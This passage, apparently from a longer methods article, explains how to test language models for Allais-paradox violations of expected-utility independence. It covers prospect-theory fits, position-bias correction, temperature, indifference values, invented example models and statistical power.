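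Two studies fitted prospect theory to Gemini-2.5-Flash, a 2025 model, and their estimates imply opposite choices in Kahneman and Tversky's problem. Ge and colleagues' parameters for gambles with stated probabilities (σ = 0.93, γ = 0.89) narrowly imply B and then D, while Wang and colleagues' parameters (σ = 0.495, γ = 0.814) imply A and then C. Both pairs of choices are consistent with the independence axiom. The studies used different gambles, and Wang and colleagues let the model reason but forbade it to calculate expected values.

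They gave GPT-5-Mini, also from 2025, the same instruction, and the resulting parameters were far from those of an expected-value maximiser (σ = 0.447, γ = 2.888). With these parameters and Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, the model would choose the safer option in all three choices. With Allais's numbers, it would choose B over A, A over B′ and D over C, and so fail only the common-consequence test. This is the clearest prediction in these studies that a model would fail one test and pass the other, but it is weak because the curve was fitted to probabilities between 10% and 90% and prizes of at most $1,700, and the prediction applies it to a 99% chance and a prize of $5 million.

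Ge and colleagues found that most models chose more like an expected-payoff maximiser when they had to add a one-sentence explanation. Requiring a longer mathematical explanation often moved their choices away from expected-payoff maximisation again. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, as its choices moved away with either kind of explanation.

Researchers can also find a weighting curve in a model's internal representations, without observing any choices. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a small model only on equations. Its internal representations of probabilities followed a curve with γ = 0.58, close to the human median. But this curve describes how the model represents probabilities, and a model's choices may not match its representations. In the same study, LLaMA-3-70B's internal representations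 of gambles could account for 66% of the variation in human choices in one large dataset, while the model's own choices accounted for only 14%.

A direct test avoids most of these problems because it compares the model's answers to the two choices without assuming any value or weighting function. A fitted curve also has to be very accurate to replace a direct test. In Wang and colleagues' numerical gambles, the curve for Qwen2.5-32B was one of the better fits, yet it missed the model's choice rates by 16 percentage points on average. The average common-ratio effect in the connected experiment with people was 10 points, so a 16-point error could hide an effect as large as the human one or suggest one that doesn't exist.

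## How to run both tests on a language model and read the result

An experimenter can run both tests by giving a model three connected choices and finding, for each one, the high prize at which its preference switches. McGranaghan and colleagues did this with people. A language model can answer thousands of separate questions without getting tired or remembering earlier ones, so the experimenter can run the same design more thoroughly.

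### Choosing the problems

The grid from the human experiment is a sensible starting point, with p at 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 and r at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. It includes values close to the classic numbers and the low values of p and r at which the two tests diverged most in people. The choice between A and B doesn't depend on r, so the 20 combinations require 44 comparisons: four between A and B, 20 between A and B′, and 20 between C and D.

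In the human experiment, the middle prize was p × $30, which made $30 the expected-value benchmark in every comparison. It helps to keep that proportion but change the amounts. With $70 in place of $30, for example, A at p = 0.9 becomes $63 for sure. Textbooks discuss the classic problems at length, so a model may recall either the answers most people give or the ones textbooks call consistent. To check for this, the experimenter can also ask a classic problem twice, once in its usual form and once in a new setting with the same prizes and probabilities. If the answers differ, recall or wording is affecting them.

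Each question should state every outcome, including the chance of winning nothing. At p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, B′ has a 1% chance of paying nothing, and a model that overlooks this chance will appear to prefer blends. The experimenter should also include some questions in which the high prize equals the middle prize. B, B′ and D then offer the same money as the safer option but a lower chance of winning it, so a model that chooses any of them has probably misread the question.

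### Asking the questions

Each question needs a fresh context. If the model's first answer is still in the context, the model may simply match it when answering the second question.

The order of the options can strongly affect which one a model picks. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models choices between investment portfolios, including some in which both options were the same portfolio. An unbiased model would pick each label half of the time. GPT-4o picked its favoured label about 99.5% of the time on average, and the least biased model, Llama 3.1 8B, still did so 58% of the time. This bias does little harm when one option is clearly better, but the Allais tests depend on choices near indifference, where it can determine the answer.

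Buchanan and Foster corrected for position bias by swapping the options and comparing the log-odds of the two answers, where the log-odds of a probability q is ln(q/(1−q)). Suppose a model picks the first option 95% of the time when it is the safer one and 93% of the time when it is the riskier one. The log-odds are 2.94 and 2.59, and half the difference is 0.18, which corresponds to choosing the safer option 54% of the time without the bias. Averaging the raw rates of choosing the safer option, 95% and 7%, would give 51% and hide most of the preference. The correction assumes that position adds the same amount to the log-odds in both versions.

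The first option in their questions always had the label A, so the correction removes the combined effect of position and label. Swapping the order and the labels independently gives four versions of each question and shows whether position or label matters.

With an open model, the experimenter can read the probability of each answer directly from the model's internal scores. Most closed models don't provide these scores, so Buchanan and Foster asked OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each question 20 to 50 times. Repeated sampling works poorly when position bias is extreme, because the experimenter can't tell from 20 identical answers how strong the underlying preference is.

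The experimenter also has to choose a temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. For one-word answers, the temperature divides the log-odds. If the log-odds of the safer option are 2 in the first choice and 0.2 in the second, then at a temperature of 1 the model takes it 88% of the time in the first and 55% in the second, a net effect of 33 percentage points. At a temperature of 0.1, the shares are almost 100% and 88%, and the net effect is 12 points. Temperature doesn't change which option the model chooses more often, so indifference values are a better basis for comparison than choice shares.

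It is best to run the whole grid twice, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off. Buchanan and Foster studied only one-word answers without reasoning. When a model reasons first, its answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so the experimenter has to sample complete responses instead of reading a single probability. The two runs may give very different results, since reasoning models often choose as if they were calculating expected values.

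### Finding the indifference values

For each of the 44 comparisons, the experimenter raises the high prize in steps and finds where the corrected log-odds cross zero. McGranaghan and colleagues had people mark that point on a list of prizes, but some researchers have argued that such lists draw answers towards the middle. Asking about each prize separately avoids this problem.

Prizes near the crossing point are the most useful, because the information in one answer is proportional to q(1−q), where q is the probability of choosing the safer option. One answer at q = 50% gives about as much information as five at 95% or 25 at 99%. A few widely spaced prizes are enough to locate the crossing point roughly, and most of the remaining questions should use prizes close to it.

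As in the human experiment, the two shifts should use separate estimates of the value for C against D, so that an error in one estimate can't create an apparent effect in both shifts. With a model, the two estimates can come from different wordings of the question.

With nine prizes, four versions and five wordings, the design has 7,920 questions for each reasoning setting. Sampling each question 20 times produces 158,400 answers, but an open model without reasoning needs to answer each question only once.

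### Two invented cases

Suppose two models give the following indifference values at M = $27, p = 0.9 and r = 0.1. The models and numbers are invented.

| | A against B | A against B′ | C against D | Common-ratio shift | Common-consequence shift | Mixture shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $36 | $30 | $30 | +$6 | $0 | +$6 |
| Model 2 | $30 | $36 | $30 | $0 | +$6 | −$6 |

With a high prize of $33, Model 1 chooses A over B, B′ over A, and D over C, so it fails only the common-ratio test. Model 2 chooses B over A, A over B′, and D over C, so it fails only the common-consequence test. At $28, both models take the safer option every time, and at $40 they take the riskier one. An experimenter who used only those two prizes would conclude that both models obey the independence axiom.

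Model 1 behaves as if it cancels the 90% chance of $27 that A and B′ share, but it favors certainty when it compares A with B.

But an expected-value calculation would also give Model 1's two matching values. The model might calculate when a question looks complicated and take the sure money when the question looks simple. The experimenter can separate these explanations by looking for other values of p and r at which the model's value for C against D is not $30. If the model cancels, its value for A against B′ will move in the same way, and if it calculates, both values will stay at $30.

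Model 2 behaves as if it undoes the scaling, treating C and D as a 10% chance to play A or B, but it reacts to losing certainty when B′ replaces A. Choosing B also means giving up certainty, yet the model's value for B is $30, which shows no such reaction. A small fixed bonus for certainty could explain the difference, because when r is 0.1 the bonus affects the value for B′ ten times as much as the value for B. If the bonus is worth 54 cents, the three values are $30.60, $36 and $30, which would be hard to tell apart from Model 2's.

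Other preferences would produce almost the same numbers, but two variations on the choice between A and B′ can separate them. One lowers the shared prize from $27 to $26 in both options, so that nothing is certain. The other replaces the 1% chance of nothing in B′ with a 1% chance of $1. The table shows the indifference values that four simple explanations predict, assuming that utility is proportional to money:

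| Explanation | A against B | A against B′ | C against D | A against B′, shared $26 | A against B′, lowest prize $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of $0.54 for certainty | $30.60 | $36.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 | $35.89 |
| Penalty of $0.27 for each possible outcome | $30.30 | $36.00 | $30.00 | $33.00 | $35.89 |
| Penalty of $0.54 for any chance of nothing | $30.60 | $36.00 | $30.00 | $36.00 | $29.89 |
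| Probability weighting, w(q) = q^1.34 | $31.09 | $36.10 | $31.09 | $35.91 | $35.76 |

If the value drops to $30 when the shared prize is $26, the cause was certainty. If it drops to $30 when the lowest prize is $1, the cause was an aversion to winning nothing. If it hardly changes in either variation, probability weighting is the best of the four explanations.

### What each combination of results would suggest

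| Result | What it would suggest | A rival explanation | A follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both effects | The model is drawn to certainty or distorts probabilities near 0 and 1 | It is repeating the answers that people give in published experiments | Use new numbers and an unfamiliar setting |
| Common-ratio effect only | The model cancels the outcome that A and B′ share | Its choices between C and D are noisier than those between A and B | Raise the high prize until the model prefers the gamble; an effect due to noise should reverse |
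| Common-consequence effect only | The model undoes the scaling but reacts to losing certainty | It has trouble evaluating lotteries with three outcomes | Lower the shared prize slightly so that neither option is certain |
| Neither effect | The model obeys independence at this p and r | It always gambles, or the prizes are too far from its indifference values | Check that its answers switch as the high prize rises |
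| Reversed common-consequence effect, with or without a common-ratio effect | The model likes blends, as people do at low p | It overlooks the small chance of nothing in B′ | List the chance of nothing first |

A result at a single p and r can easily have several causes, so the pattern across the grid is more informative. In people, the common-ratio effect grew as r fell, and the common-consequence effect reversed as p fell. Reproducing both trends would be much stronger evidence that a model resembles people than giving the typical answers to Allais's problem, because memorising those answers would not be expected to produce either trend.

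Two further controls help interpret the "neither" result. The first is to run the grid without reasoning, which shows whether the model is consistent only when it calculates. The second is to test prizes on both sides of the indifference value and apply the strong choice test to each model separately, which helps avoid mistaking a noisy model for an inconsistent one.

### Why choices don't identify a process

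Even a clear pattern of choices can come from several processes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* with the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite expected value. They asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play. Twenty-six named a finite amount at a temperature of 0.7, and the median was $10. People also offer small amounts, so the models seemed to share human caution.

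Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which gives it an expected value of $21. This limit removes the largest prizes and makes the game worse, so a cautious person should offer the same amount or less. Of the 28 models, 26 bid close to $21. At least half of the models had offered $10 or less for the full game, so at least 12 offered more for the worse one.

A constant level of caution can't explain that increase. Perhaps the models calculate the expected value when it is finite and otherwise name an amount that sounds reasonable. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't identify what causes the behaviour, which could be the training data, instruction tuning, safety policies or the prominence of mathematics in the question. Most of the models had reasoning mode switched off, and the prompt asked for only a number, so there was usually no written reasoning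 to examine.

Changing the prompt doesn't settle the matter either. When the researchers added "Imagine you are a human" at a temperature of 0, the number of response patterns they classed as human-like rose from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 73 patterns stayed in the same category. They based these categories on earlier research and did not ask people the same questions.

The Allais tests have the same limits. If a model chooses A over B and D over C, it might be weighting probabilities, responding to the words "for sure", or recalling a textbook. Varying the question can rule out explanations that predict a different answer, but others will usually remain. With an open model, researchers could also alter its internal representation of certainty and check whether its choices change.

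### Incomplete preferences

An Allais pattern might not violate the independence axiom. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, describes an alternative theory that the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1986. It drops the assumption that a person can compare any two options, and can then accommodate Allais's choices without violating independence.

For example (not Levi's own), suppose that someone can't decide between two utility functions. With a high prize of $33 and p = 0.9, one function favours the safer option in all three choices and the other favours the riskier option in all three, so the person has no settled preference in any of them. If forced to choose, they might pick the option with the better worst outcome. They would then choose A over both B and B′, which can pay nothing. C and D can both pay nothing, so this rule doesn't decide between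 them, and the person might choose the larger prize. These choices are the typical violation in both tests, although each utility function obeys independence.

This person would give the same indifference value for B and B′, so their common-ratio and common-consequence shifts would be equal. Incomplete preferences of this kind could therefore explain a model that shows both effects equally, but not Model 1 or Model 2, which would require a tie-breaking rule that treats B and B′ differently.

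To test for incomplete preferences, the experimenter could add "no preference" as a third answer. A model with complete preferences should give that answer only near one value of the high prize, while a model with incomplete preferences should give it over a wide range of values. But some models may use "no preference" as a polite way to avoid choosing. A third option can also change how models choose between the other two, so it is safer to ask the three-answer questions separately from the main test.

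Helzner also borrows Levi's distinction between accepting a standard and living up to it. People who accept the rules of arithmetic still make mistakes in sums, and a violation of independence could be a similar mistake. The experimenter could show a model its two answers with an argument for independence and let it choose again, as Slovic and Tversky did with people. A model might agree with whatever it reads, so other sessions should present Allais's argument instead.

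### How large an effect the tests could miss

When a test finds no effect, the experimenter needs to work out how large an effect it could have detected. Helzner did this for a related measure he calls sensitivity to expected utility. This measure is zero when choices are random and rises as they follow expected utility more closely. He measured it for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at five temperatures, using about 300 choices at each.

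GPT-4o's sensitivity fell as the temperature rose, but Claude's showed no clear trend. In a task about insurance claims, the estimate for Claude was a drop of 2.9 per unit of temperature, with a 90% interval from a drop of 43 to a rise of 31. Helzner calculated that the study could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more, so it would probably have missed a drop as large as GPT-4o's, which was about 25. The result therefore doesn't show that temperature has no effect on Claude.

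A similar calculation gives the number of answers an experimenter needs for the Allais tests. If a model chooses the safer option about half of the time in both choices, and each choice gets n independent answers, the standard error of the net effect is √(0.5/n). With 50 answers per choice, the margin of error is about ±20 percentage points. In the connected experiment with people, the average effects were 10 points for common ratio and −6 for common consequence. An 80% chance of detecting effects of those sizes would require about 390 answers per choice for common ratio and 1,090 for common consequence.

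Asking the same question a thousand times measures a model's response to that wording very precisely, but another wording may give a different result. Helzner notes that his own findings may not generalise to other items, because he used the same 30 at every temperature. Reading the answer probabilities from an open model removes the sampling error, but the result may still depend on the wording.

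In simulations, Helzner found that doubling the number of choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in estimated sensitivity by 27%. Replacing half of the 50 choices with lotteries that had stated probabilities did not detectably improve the result. For the Allais tests, however, the type of question matters a lot. With a high prize of $40, Model 1 and Model 2 would look like expected-utility maximisers no matter how many times the experimenter asked.

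A general sensitivity score can't replace the two tests either. As Helzner notes, a low score could mean that a decision-maker chooses randomly or consistently follows a different rule. Model 1 and Model 2 could receive similar scores even though they violate independence in different ways.

The experimenter can check the design on models with known preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045 on their scale. On new questions, they measured values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. For the Allais tests, the experimenter could train one copy to answer like Model 1, another like Model 2, and a third like a noisy expected-utility maximiser. If the results didn't distinguish these copies, the design's results for other models would mean little.
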